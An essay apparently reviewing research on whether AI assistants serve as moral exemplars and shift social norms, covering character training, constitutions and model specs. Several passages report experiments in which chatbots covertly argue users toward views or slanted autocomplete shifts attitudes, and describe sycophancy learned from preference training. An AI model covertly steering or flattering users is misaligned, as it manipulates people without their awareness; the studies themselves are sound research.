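People can approve of an answer without admiring whatever produced it. Participants in a study by Aharoni and colleagues preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to the students'. The researchers then asked them how willing they would be to ask an AI for moral advice, and the average was 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The participants had not been told how their own ratings of the explanations came out.

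In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 dilemmas from people and from two models in the GPT-3.5 family, then asked 153 new participants to say whether they agreed with each answer and guess whether a person or an AI had written it. Participants guessed correctly 64 percent of the time for one model and 71 percent for the other. On the most distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, they agreed with the models more than with the people, though the difference was statistically significant only for the newer model. Participants agreed less with answers they *believed* an AI had written, regardless of who had actually written them.

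Garcia and colleagues conclude that people recognise good moral writing by AI but tend not to credit AI with it. If so, they admire an imaginary human author instead. But participants guessed the authorship themselves, and some may have attributed answers to a machine because they disliked them. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the authorship labels, and the prejudice against AI that they found seems too weak by itself to rule out admiration.

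Manoli and colleagues found another sign of reluctance when they compared an assistant that installed malicious software with one that did nothing wrong. The misconduct made people see the assistant as more of a wrongdoer, and this effect was larger when the assistant was a chatbot than when it was a human. It also made them see the assistant as less capable of good, but that effect was larger for the human. Perhaps people thought the chatbot was less capable of good to begin with. If people readily blame machines but give them little moral credit, an assistant will more easily become a bad example than an admired one.

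### A nurse at three in the morning

Suppose a frightened patient asks a nurse for the fifth time whether his operation will go well. She is near the end of a double shift, but she sits down and answers as kindly as she did the first time. Another patient types the same question to an AI assistant five times and gets five equally kind answers. Even if the words were identical, most people would probably admire the nurse more.

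The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2009 idea of credibility-enhancing displays helps explain why. People can profess values they don't hold, so learners who believed everything they heard would be easy to exploit. They do better to look for actions that someone would avoid if they didn't hold the professed belief. A forager who says that a mushroom is safe becomes much more convincing when she eats one.

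An act is convincing evidence of a value when a hypocrite would expect to lose something by doing it. The forager who believes the mushroom is safe expects to lose nothing by eating it, and eating it convinces others because a liar would refuse. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much more likely the act is from someone who holds the value than from someone who doesn't, and Bayes' rule can quantify this. For example, an observer might start out thinking there is an even chance that the nurse, or the assistant, really values patience. This figure and the others are invented.

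| Who is patient | Chance of patience if the value is real | Chance of patience if it isn't | Observer's new estimate that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested nurse, three in the afternoon | 95% | 75% | 56% |
| Tired nurse, three in the morning | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Assistant, any hour | 99% | 99% | 50% |

A nurse's patience is stronger evidence that she cares when she works at night, because fewer indifferent nurses would stay patient then. An assistant doesn't get tired, so an observer would expect it to answer just as kindly whether or not it cared. Its patience therefore gives the observer no evidence either way.

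One argument against treating assistants as moral exemplars is that they seem to sacrifice nothing by being patient or honest, so their good conduct gives people little reason to believe in their values or to admire them. An assistant also can't show people, as a tired nurse who stays patient can, that patience is worth some suffering and that a tired human being is capable of it.

The argument is weaker for honesty than for patience. Suppose the bookkeeper asks an assistant three times to agree that her report is flawless, and each time it politely repeats that one figure is wrong. Suppose also that an assistant trained mainly to please would do this only 20 percent of the time, and one trained to be honest 90 percent of the time. Her estimate that she is dealing with an honest assistant should then rise from 50 to 82 percent, as much as it would for the tired nurse. An assistant's conduct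 can be informative even if the assistant doesn't suffer, as long as a worse assistant would have behaved differently.

In this case, she learns that the assistant is reliable. People value a thermometer's reliability without admiring the thermometer, so credibility alone may not be enough to complete the second step of the argument. Researchers could test this by showing people the same patient conversation, attributing it to a tired nurse, a rested nurse or an assistant, and measuring both how much they admire the nurse or assistant and how patiently they then help a confused stranger.

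### Borrowed and imagined costs

Fiction shows that hardship doesn't have to be real to make someone's conduct admirable. Readers admire Atticus Finch, the lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose neighbours turn on him and whose children are attacked because he defends Tom Robinson. None of this happened, but readers imagine it as they read. The example therefore doesn't show that people admire conduct that appears to involve no hardship. An assistant could claim to be exhausted, but it would be lying, and users would have less reason to admire its honesty.

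An assistant's good conduct can cost its developer money. If it refuses to write the bookkeeper's evasive email, she may cancel her subscription. A company that cared only about revenue would be less likely to build an assistant that risks this, so the refusal could be a credible display by the company. But the bookkeeper would have to see it that way, and a refusal can also protect a company from lawsuits. Even if she is impressed, she may admire the people who made the assistant rather than the assistant.

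Children may not care whether a robot's generosity involves a real sacrifice. The robot in the sticker game had no use for stickers, but children value them, so an eight-year-old may have thought it was giving up something it wanted. Nobody asked the children whether they believed this. If those who did were the ones who copied the robot's generosity, then apparent sacrifice matters to children as well as adults, but children see it in cases where adults don't.

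### Goodness within reach

Even strong admiration may not lead people to act. *Beyond admiration* quotes Aristotle against Zagzebski's account. He thought that emulation also involves distress, which we feel when we see that "persons whose nature is like our own" have good things we could acquire ourselves. An assistant's nature is not much like the bookkeeper's, so she might admire its patience without reproaching herself for lacking it, just as she might admire a perfect memory.

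Experiments with human exemplars suggest that exemplars are more effective when people could realistically match them. Han, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*, gave 59 Korean undergraduates stories about students who volunteered. The attainable and unattainable versions of the stories differed only in the hours volunteered. In one story, a student tutored disadvantaged children for an hour a week in the attainable version and about 15 hours in the unattainable one. A third group read ordinary news reports.

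Six weeks later, volunteering had increased significantly more among people who had read the attainable stories than among those who had read the news. The unattainable stories had no detectable advantage over the news. When the researchers compared the two kinds of story directly, they found a significant difference in whether people volunteered at all, but not in how many hours they volunteered. This is only modest evidence because each group had fewer than 20 people.

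In the second experiment, 107 students at a middle school spent eight weekly lessons discussing exemplars. Two classes discussed people they knew, such as a teacher who volunteered, and two discussed figures such as Mother Teresa and Martin Luther King. Students found both kinds of exemplar about equally excellent and uplifting, but thought the people they knew were much easier to emulate. Twelve weeks after the first survey, the classes that had discussed familiar people reported more voluntary service.

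Two groups with similar feelings about their exemplars behaved differently, which is some evidence against the third premise. But attainability may not explain the difference. The exemplars in the first two classes were also familiar, and a student whose teacher volunteers can join her. Han and colleagues also had to assign whole classes rather than individual students.

Whether an assistant is an attainable exemplar depends on what the user tries to emulate. The bookkeeper will never be as even-tempered as something that can't get tired, and if she tried, she might conclude that only machines can be patient. But when an assistant writes, "I entered that payment twice, and the correct total is £4,310", she can admit and correct a mistake of her own the same way in her next email. Grigoletto distinguishes strict emulation of exemplars from following them by inference. The bookkeeper could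 follow the assistant by inference, working out from its admission what a person with a client and a reputation should do.

An assistant may have one advantage over a saint. Han and colleagues note that people who compare themselves with extreme exemplars can feel inferior and come to resent them. The bookkeeper might resent a colleague who never loses his temper, but she has less reason to feel inferior to software. If so, she may be able to learn from its example because she doesn't see it as a rival. She would then use the assistant more as a demonstration of how to do something well than as a standard for her character.

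### Apologies without accountability

Deb Roy, a professor at MIT, has a more basic objection to learning from assistants' moral speech. In his *Atlantic* essay *Words Without Consequence*, Roy (2026) argues that people are gradually learning to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". In a passage quoted by MIT News, he argues that social disapproval, legal penalties and reputational damage restrain what people say because their words can make their own futures worse, and that a language model has no such future at stake.

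Promises and apologies depend especially on that restraint. When the bookkeeper apologises to her client and promises to check her figures, she gives the client grounds to blame her if the mistake happens again. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots cannot do this. A serious apology accepts responsibility and commits the speaker to reform, while a chatbot's apology is closer to a recorded apology to callers on hold. In one of their examples, a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that its wrong answer the other day had cost them $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" and wanted to make things right before it had found out what the answer was about.

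If the bookkeeper took such apologies as her standard, she might learn to apologise fluently without committing to do better. She would send her client a graceful email, then make the same mistake the next month. This danger is more specific than a general decline in the meaning of words and would be easier to detect, since researchers could compare how often people repeat a mistake after apologising for it.

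The broader claim is still a prediction. People have heard recorded apologies for decades without obviously valuing a friend's apology less, although those recordings weren't interactive. In the railway game, a robot with no more accountability than a chatbot apologised for its mistakes, and its human teammates became more open about their own. But the game was short, and Roy is concerned with effects over years.

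Magnus and colleagues allow that an AI's apologies could become useful if they varied with the facts, for example if the AI apologised more for serious errors and declined to apologise when it had made none. Users could then learn from the AI which mistakes call for an apology, even if they thought nobody was really sorry.

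## From single users to whole populations

A bookkeeper who learns from her AI assistant when to apologise changes her own habits without changing what other bookkeepers expect of each other. Small effects on individual users could add up to a different norm if they pushed many people in the same direction and those people then saw one another behaving differently.

### Who asks about right and wrong

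Assistants certainly reach enough people. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, cites an OpenAI figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in all by late September.

Few conversations concern contested public questions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its assistant Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. These categories miss most private moral questions, such as whether to tell a client about a wrong figure. The percentages also count conversations rather than people, so someone who asks one moral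 question among a hundred requests barely affects them. Even if only one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users asked a moral question in a given week, that would be 1.2 million people.

Zheng and her co-authors asked 695 Americans how often they seek moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). People who prayed and attended services more often also sought this advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two studies, even though Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle.

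The main reason seems to be that religious people ask everyone for moral advice more often. When the researchers controlled for how often people consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious, the link between religious practice and asking a chatbot shrank by 81 percent in one study and 66 percent in the other. Some of this may be an artefact, because participants reported their prayers and their use of chatbots and other sources on the same seven-point scale, and some people tend to tick higher numbers than others.

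If the finding holds, most people who ask an assistant moral questions also ask friends and family, who can correct the assistant's advice. But in those conversations, users may also pass on what the assistant told them.

### One person with the wrong threshold

Even if researchers knew exactly how far assistants had moved the average user, they could not tell from that alone whether a norm would change. Granovetter (1978) explains why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must do something before she will do it too. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold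 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends with one rioter, because nobody is willing to be second after the first person breaks a window. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

In general, let F(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and r(*t*) the share who have joined by time *t*. Then

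r(*t* + 1) = F(r(*t*)),

and the process stops when the share who have joined equals the share whose thresholds that number satisfies.

Social norms fit this model well because Bicchieri's conditional preference is a threshold, since people conform if they believe *enough* others do. Suppose a firm has 100 bookkeepers whose thresholds for admitting mistakes match those of Granovetter's second crowd. One admits her mistakes whatever the others do, and nobody follows her. The table shows what happens if an assistant makes some of the bookkeepers more willing to admit mistakes.

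| What the assistant changes | Change in average threshold | Bookkeepers who end up admitting mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| The 50 most reluctant people each need 10 fewer examples | −5 | 1 |
| One person needs 1 example instead of 2 | −0.01 | 100 |

The larger average change has no effect because the second person is still missing. Most experiments on assistants report average effects, such as the 13-point effect of advice about the laptop, which aren't enough to tell the second row from the third.

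The spread of thresholds matters as well. Granovetter also considers crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases towards 12.2, the number of rioters rises slowly to about 6, then jumps to nearly 100 just past that point. So an assistant that made some people more willing to own up and others less willing could change a norm without changing the average threshold.

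The model makes the outcome look too fragile because its people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people occasionally act against their thresholds, with an average error rate of about 3 percent. The researchers drew crowds of 100 from the bell curve at its critical point. With exact thresholds, almost everyone joined in about a quarter of the crowds, and the rest stalled. With slight randomness, participation rose to 100 percent within 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted by chance wherever a gap in the thresholds had stopped the spread. Crowds of 1,000 reached full participation in 10 rounds, but groups of 10 remained hard to predict.

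Average willingness therefore predicts the behavior of large crowds better than Granovetter's example suggests, at least when everyone can see everyone else. But bookkeepers mostly see the people in their own office, so a profession like theirs is closer to thousands of groups of ten than to one crowd of a million. If AI assistants did change its norms, they would probably do so in some offices and not in other, similar ones.

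### Leanings that don't cancel out

Unlike the random errors in Macy and Evtushenko's model, an assistant's errors are not independent of one another, because the same system advises everyone who uses it.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose advisers each lean one way or the other on some question, with a standard deviation of *s* points on a 100-point scale, and that the leanings of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ. Across *N* advisers, the typical size of the average leaning is

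*s* × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

If 10,000 people each ask a different friend, and the friends' leanings are unrelated and typically 10 points in size, the average leaning is about 0.1 points, because the friends who are too harsh nearly cancel out those who are too lenient. If they all ask one assistant that leans by 10 points, the average is 10. If they ask many assistants whose leanings have a correlation of 0.25, the average is still about 5. Competition between developers therefore reduces the average leaning only if their models lean in different directions.

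Real friends' leanings aren't independent either, because people in the same town share a culture. Newspapers and television also brought one set of leanings to millions, but newspaper readers know that others see the same page. An assistant gives its advice in private, so the bookkeeper can't easily tell whether it gives everyone the same answer or has tailored its answer to her case.

There is some evidence that models share leanings. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real requests for writing help to make almost 2.5 million prompts. On a subset of 20 political issues, all the models tested leaned the same way.

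In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked a range of models to advise on realistic moral dilemmas or to predict what people would decide. They found that the models shared two leanings. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models consistently favoured inaction over action and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes" even when the situation was logically the same.

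For the bookkeeper, the two biases can work together or against each other depending on how she words her question. Suppose an unbiased adviser would recommend telling the client in half of such cases. Suppose also that the bias towards inaction takes 10 percentage points off that figure, and that the bias towards "no" takes 15 points off whatever "yes" would mean. (All three figures are invented.)

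| Question | Advice to tell the client |
|---|---|
| "Should I tell the client?" | 50 − 10 − 15 = 25% |
| "Should I keep quiet about it?" | 50 − 10 + 15 = 55% |
| Average, if half of users ask each way | 40% |

The bias towards "no" makes a great difference to each user, but it cancels out across the population if people ask whether to act as often as they ask whether to refrain, leaving the bias towards inaction. In practice, most people probably ask whether to act, in which case both biases would push the population towards inaction.

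Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into a chatbot, and found evidence that it contributes to the biases. If so, the biases do not come from human writing alone, and a few companies' training methods may have added a preference that the public never held as strongly.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. They conclude that some earlier claims about models' moral views don't hold. This label effect may matter little across a population, since few people label their options when they ask for advice. Researchers can be more confident of a moral leaning that appears across many different wordings.

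A shared leaning has an effect only if people adopt it, and they sometimes do. In one of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed.

### Words that spread

The best evidence that a machine's habits can spread through a population comes from language. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, especially "delve", far more than people did. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in 824,634 podcast episodes. Writers can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them, so the researchers kept only episodes that a trained classifier judged to be unscripted conversation. They estimated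 how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT from a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and that had followed a similar trend before its release in November 2022.

| Podcasts | "Delve", 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | "Delve", last six months of data (to April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above the estimate | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
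| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample across all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

Words other than "delve" spread too. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and some, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", have remained more common. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar early trend in about 1,000 talks at machine-learning conferences, though speakers often script those talks.

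After its rise, the use of "delve" fell below its original level. OpenAI's newer models stopped favouring the word, but that alone should only have returned it to that level. The further drop suggests that speakers began to avoid the word once listeners recognised it as a sign of AI.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told it to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

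So people can take on a machine's habits without noticing and use them with other people, which is what slow moral influence would require. But people risk neither loss nor disapproval by saying "mug", whereas admitting a mistake can lose them a client, so they have more reason to resist that habit. The experiment also tested people within minutes, and they may have seen the test as another round of the same game.

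People might also take longer to drop a moral leaning than a word. "Delve" was easy to notice and mock. If assistants make people slightly more willing to let small errors go, no single phrase reveals the change, and a colleague who says "it's probably best to leave it" sounds like any cautious colleague.

### A solution that faded

An earlier experiment from the same research centre points the other way. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), 177 people looked for the highest-scoring route of eight moves through a small network in which each move won or lost points. Each player first saw the previous player's route and could copy it. The researchers built 1,600 chains of eight players, and in half of them the second player was an algorithm. Players did not know whether the previous player was human.

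People in this task tended to avoid routes that began with a large loss, even if a bigger gain followed, while the algorithm tended to favor them. In networks where people's caution lowered their scores, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which could be chance, and there was no advantage from the fifth place on. People copied the algorithm's routes less than human routes that scored equally well, apparently because they disliked the early losses.

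This suggests that people drop what they learn from a machine when it goes against their own inclinations. Admitting a mistake resembles those routes because the loss comes first and the benefit, a client's trust, comes later if at all. Leaving a mistake alone brings no early loss. Candour learned from an assistant might therefore fade as colleagues pass it on, while a bias towards inaction, which people already have to some extent, would survive.

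But the algorithm appeared only once in each chain, while assistants remain available after one conversation. In Brinkmann and colleagues' computer simulation, gains persisted when algorithms appeared throughout the chain. Similarly, a new bookkeeper learns both from her colleagues and from the assistant that taught them. The assistant's influence could last as long as it keeps behaving the same way, even if little of that influence would remain once the assistant was gone.

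### Arguments that users don't notice

An AI assistant's leaning can affect what people think while they are busy with another task. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it influenced both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

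*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this to several issues, including the death penalty, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants who saw slanted autocomplete suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before the second experiment, which involved 1,097 people. This let them measure how far each person had moved.

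Scientific American reports that even people who used none of the AI's suggested text moved towards its position, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on writers persuading themselves by putting their names to the AI's sentences. Seeing a suggestion while forming a view seems to be enough, and participants were mostly unaware of its influence.

Velez and colleagues tested covert influence in conditions much closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used an unmodified chatbot, while others used one that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some users of the unmodified chatbot had one openly persuasive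 conversation about universal basic income.

The eight weeks moved support for a $1,500 monthly basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single conversation moved it by 21 points. Before the main test, the researchers ran a smaller one in which they paid people to discuss social media with either a balanced chatbot or one that secretly favoured social media. The table gives the effects on overall attitudes.

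| Type of influence | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument, everyone assigned to it | 0.03 |
| The same, estimated for people who received the argument | 0.07 |
| Secretly slanted discussion of social media | 0.17 |
| The same, three weeks later | 0.10 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

Most of the difference between this study and the autocomplete experiments probably comes from how much attention people gave the issue. Williams-Ceci and colleagues made everyone write about it. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to steer people towards economics. When it came up, the relevant sentences had a median length of 54 words,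 compared with 212 in the open conversation. The social media test shows that a hidden slant works considerably better when people are discussing the subject.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.10, about three times the overall figure. The researchers formed this group after the fact, so the comparison is only suggestive.

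Moral influence would have more opportunities than persuasion about basic income, which comes up only occasionally. An assistant shows how it handles errors, unwelcome truths and awkward requests in the course of ordinary work, so people could learn from its example in conversations that nobody would classify as moral. However, the study gives little support to the idea that slight pushes accumulate. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over the eight weeks. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities for persuasion later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Anyone who expects a slight moral influence to build up over months needs a reason to think it would behave differently from the persuasion in the study.

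Advice is more likely to have large effects, because a user who asks for it is paying attention. The bookkeeper who asks whether to tell her client is in something like the open conversation, though nobody has yet shown clearly that the effects of moral advice last even two weeks. She knows she is being advised, but not that the same assistant may be nudging everyone who asks towards leaving things alone. In Velez and colleagues' study, users were slightly more likely to say that the covert chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A general preference for inaction would be harder to notice, because it looks like ordinary prudence.

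### What colleagues appear to think

Assistants could also change a norm without changing anyone's opinion. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates how AI writing help changes the way readers see writers and their views. Suppose ten bookkeepers ask an assistant to polish their emails about mistakes, and it makes them all sound more relaxed about errors than they are. Each bookkeeper who reads the others' emails then concludes that her colleagues don't much mind errors. The software has caused pluralistic ignorance like that among Bicchieri's Oregon landlords.

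This possibility also avoids the reference-group objection to learning from an assistant's example, because colleagues belong to the user's reference group. An email sent under a colleague's name counts as that colleague's opinion, even if an assistant wrote it.

None of the persuasion experiments could detect this kind of change, because they assigned individuals to different assistants and measured each person's own views. The 1 percentage point effect that Velez and colleagues found would amount to one person in Granovetter's square. There, one person determined whether the riot had one participant or a hundred. Whether a change in one person would affect an office depends on who that person is and who is watching.

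To find out, researchers would have to assign whole offices, half to an assistant that points out its own errors and half to one that corrects them silently. At the start and again several months later, all employees would report how many of ten colleagues would have to admit a mistake before they would admit one themselves, which is a direct measure of their threshold. The researchers would also count real admissions. People who never use the assistant would be the most informative, because if they too became more candid in the offices where it was candid, they must have learned it from their colleagues.

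## What follows for character training

How a developer trains an assistant largely determines whether it reports its own errors or corrects them silently. This training includes character training, which aims to give an AI model stable dispositions such as honesty, fairness and care. If users pick up norms from assistants, the people who decide how an assistant handles a double payment also have some influence on how bookkeepers handle one.

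### From a document to a disposition

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, which lets it imitate many kinds of speaker. Character training makes one kind the default. It typically starts from a written specification of how the assistant should behave. Anthropic's is *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, published in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it in training to produce synthetic data (examples written by a model) and to rank responses.

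Suppose a specification asks for candor about mistakes. To produce synthetic data, the developer could have a model write thousands of conversations in which an assistant enters a payment twice, or misreads a date, and tells the user at once. Training on them makes similar replies more likely. To rank responses, the developer collects two replies to the same request, and a person or another model picks the one that fits the specification better. Preference learning turns many such choices into a score *r* for each reply. In a common version, the chance that a judge picks reply A over reply B is

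1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A candid reply that scores 2 points more than a silent one should therefore win 88 percent of the time. The developer then adjusts the model to produce high-scoring replies more often. If the judges enjoy flattery, flattering replies score well and the model learns to flatter, which Gu and colleagues consider one cause of sycophancy.

Dispositions acquired this way don't depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

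Training can also affect behaviour well beyond the examples. Askell and colleagues worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might generalise to caring more about protecting itself from blame than about the user. Candour could generalise too, so a model trained to admit bookkeeping errors might become quicker to admit that it gave bad legal advice.

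The finished model never matches the specification exactly. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, and the best Anthropic model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84 percent adherence to an earlier constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent. Both models are now old, and OpenAI has since released its own test suite, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports broad improvement over time and explains why gaps remain. For example, training lags behind changes to the document, and a model can learn to give the right answer for an unintended reason, then behave differently in a new situation.

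### What developers write about their influence

The Model Spec is OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) writes that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The assistant must never pursue its own agenda by steering users, whether through manipulation or selective emphasis. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe the laws and the range of views without taking a side, but it should plainly call slavery wrong. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes for an August 2026 update, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what the assistant can do.

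This principle restricts what an assistant may try to do to users, but it doesn't cover what they might learn from an assistant that isn't trying to influence them. Such an assistant still has to either mention the double payment or leave it out, and the bookkeeper could pick up a habit from either choice.

Askell and colleagues point out that Claude talks with a great many people, so nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society". They want it to help people reason well and to avoid "a homogenization of views". They also set it a stricter standard of honesty than most people set themselves, so it shouldn't even claim to love a gift it dislikes. But their warning about scale, like OpenAI's principle, is about opinions, and a user who shares none of an assistant's opinions can still copy the way it apologises.

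### The argument and its weak steps

The case for taking this influence into account has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Assistants' conduct changes users' norms.
2. Developers can shape that conduct.
3. The change is large enough to matter.
4. Developers should therefore choose conduct that they would want people to copy.

The second premise, that companies can change how an assistant treats people, has the best evidence. The audit results support it. Li and colleagues also found that apologies almost disappeared from OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals within two years, and that newer models gave moral reasons where an older one had given none.

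The evidence for the first premise is good on moral judgments but weak on norms. Leib and colleagues found that advice affected beliefs about norms, and Harrell and Traeger found that a bot's strategy affected how participants treated other people, but neither team measured effects beyond a single session. Nobody has yet shown that a chat assistant's example gives users a lasting belief about what other people do or approve of.

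The third premise remains open because nobody has measured the size of the effect. In Velez and colleagues' study, eight weeks of covert argument barely moved political opinion, but Granovetter's model shows that the size of an average effect is a poor predictor of whether a small group's norm will change.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need correcting, because good conduct in an assistant can be bad conduct in a person. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be very cautious about acting alone if it finds evidence of fraud during a task. Claude often can't check the context or consult a trusted colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. A bookkeeper who finds the same evidence can usually look at the other ledgers and talk to a lawyer. If she copied Claude's caution, she might let the fraud continue.

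Users may also respond to an assistant's conduct without copying it. Kim and McGill found that emotionally skilled machines made people less considerate of employees. A developer who chose warmth hoping users would imitate it could get the opposite result. Developers should instead choose conduct that makes users treat other people well, whether or not users imitate it.

How much weight this deserves depends on how much the conduct burdens users. If a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that a trait improves how users treat others, and the improvement would be worth *b*, the trait is justified if its burden on users is no more than *pb*. Candor about errors easily meets this standard because it imposes almost no burden and the bookkeeper needs correct figures anyway. It would be a good choice even if *p* were zero. The case for an assistant that sometimes objects to curt orders depends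 much more on *p*, and the present evidence doesn't justify annoying people very often.

### Would competition undo the choice?

MacAskill and Davidson (2026) make a broader case in *The importance of AI character*. They define character as stable behavioural dispositions that shape how an agent handles ethically significant situations. They focus mainly on high-stakes questions, such as whether an AI managing a new regiment would help a general who is planning a coup. But they also predict that assistants will shape users' ethical views, both directly and through "other humans who have been shaped by their AIs".

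They give particular weight to the counterargument that a developer's choice of character makes only a marginal difference. On this view, companies compete for users, so any character that users dislike will lose out, and the remaining assistants will be much alike or will let each customer choose a character. Users can also ignore an assistant's objections, split a task into innocent-looking parts, or retrain a model.

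MacAskill and Davidson reply first that the constraints are loose. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in character, and people often come to an assistant without a settled idea of what they want. Someone who asks how to vote may be happy with many kinds of answer. Second, some changes bring large benefits and cost a company almost nothing, especially in situations too rare to affect demand for its product. Third, early choices can last. People used to assistants with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with wrongdoing, whereas people used to pure tools may expect help with anything legal. Companies would then build assistants to fit whichever expectation had formed. Finally, governments will make demands about AI character once the systems are powerful, and it would be better to work out those demands in advance.

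The reply about rare situations helps least with everyday norms, because flattery might affect this quarter's subscriptions, while an assistant's behaviour in a constitutional crisis doesn't. Users tend to prefer sycophantic replies and dislike ethical refusals, so competition puts strong pressure on two of the behaviours that seem most likely to influence users. It probably puts less pressure on whether an assistant mentions an error it has already fixed, so developers have more freedom there.

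The third reply assumes less about human psychology than the argument about norms does. It requires only that people learn what to expect of *AI*, and the evidence for that is better. Manoli and colleagues found that one AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of other AIs. So a developer could help set the public's standard for assistants even if users never changed how they treated their colleagues.

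### Legitimacy, uniformity and autonomy

Some people object more to a company choosing anyone's norms than to the evidence. In a podcast interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80000_Hours, 2026), MacAskill says that a handful of AI companies currently decide how AI systems will use their discretion. The host, Rob Wiblin, replies, "Or even a handful of people inside the AI companies." Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution. At OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and any employee can propose changes. OpenAI has also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules, though it acknowledged that these were "not reflecting broad perspectives yet". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, asks in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) "what kind of AI does the world really want?",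 but the public has had little chance to answer so far.

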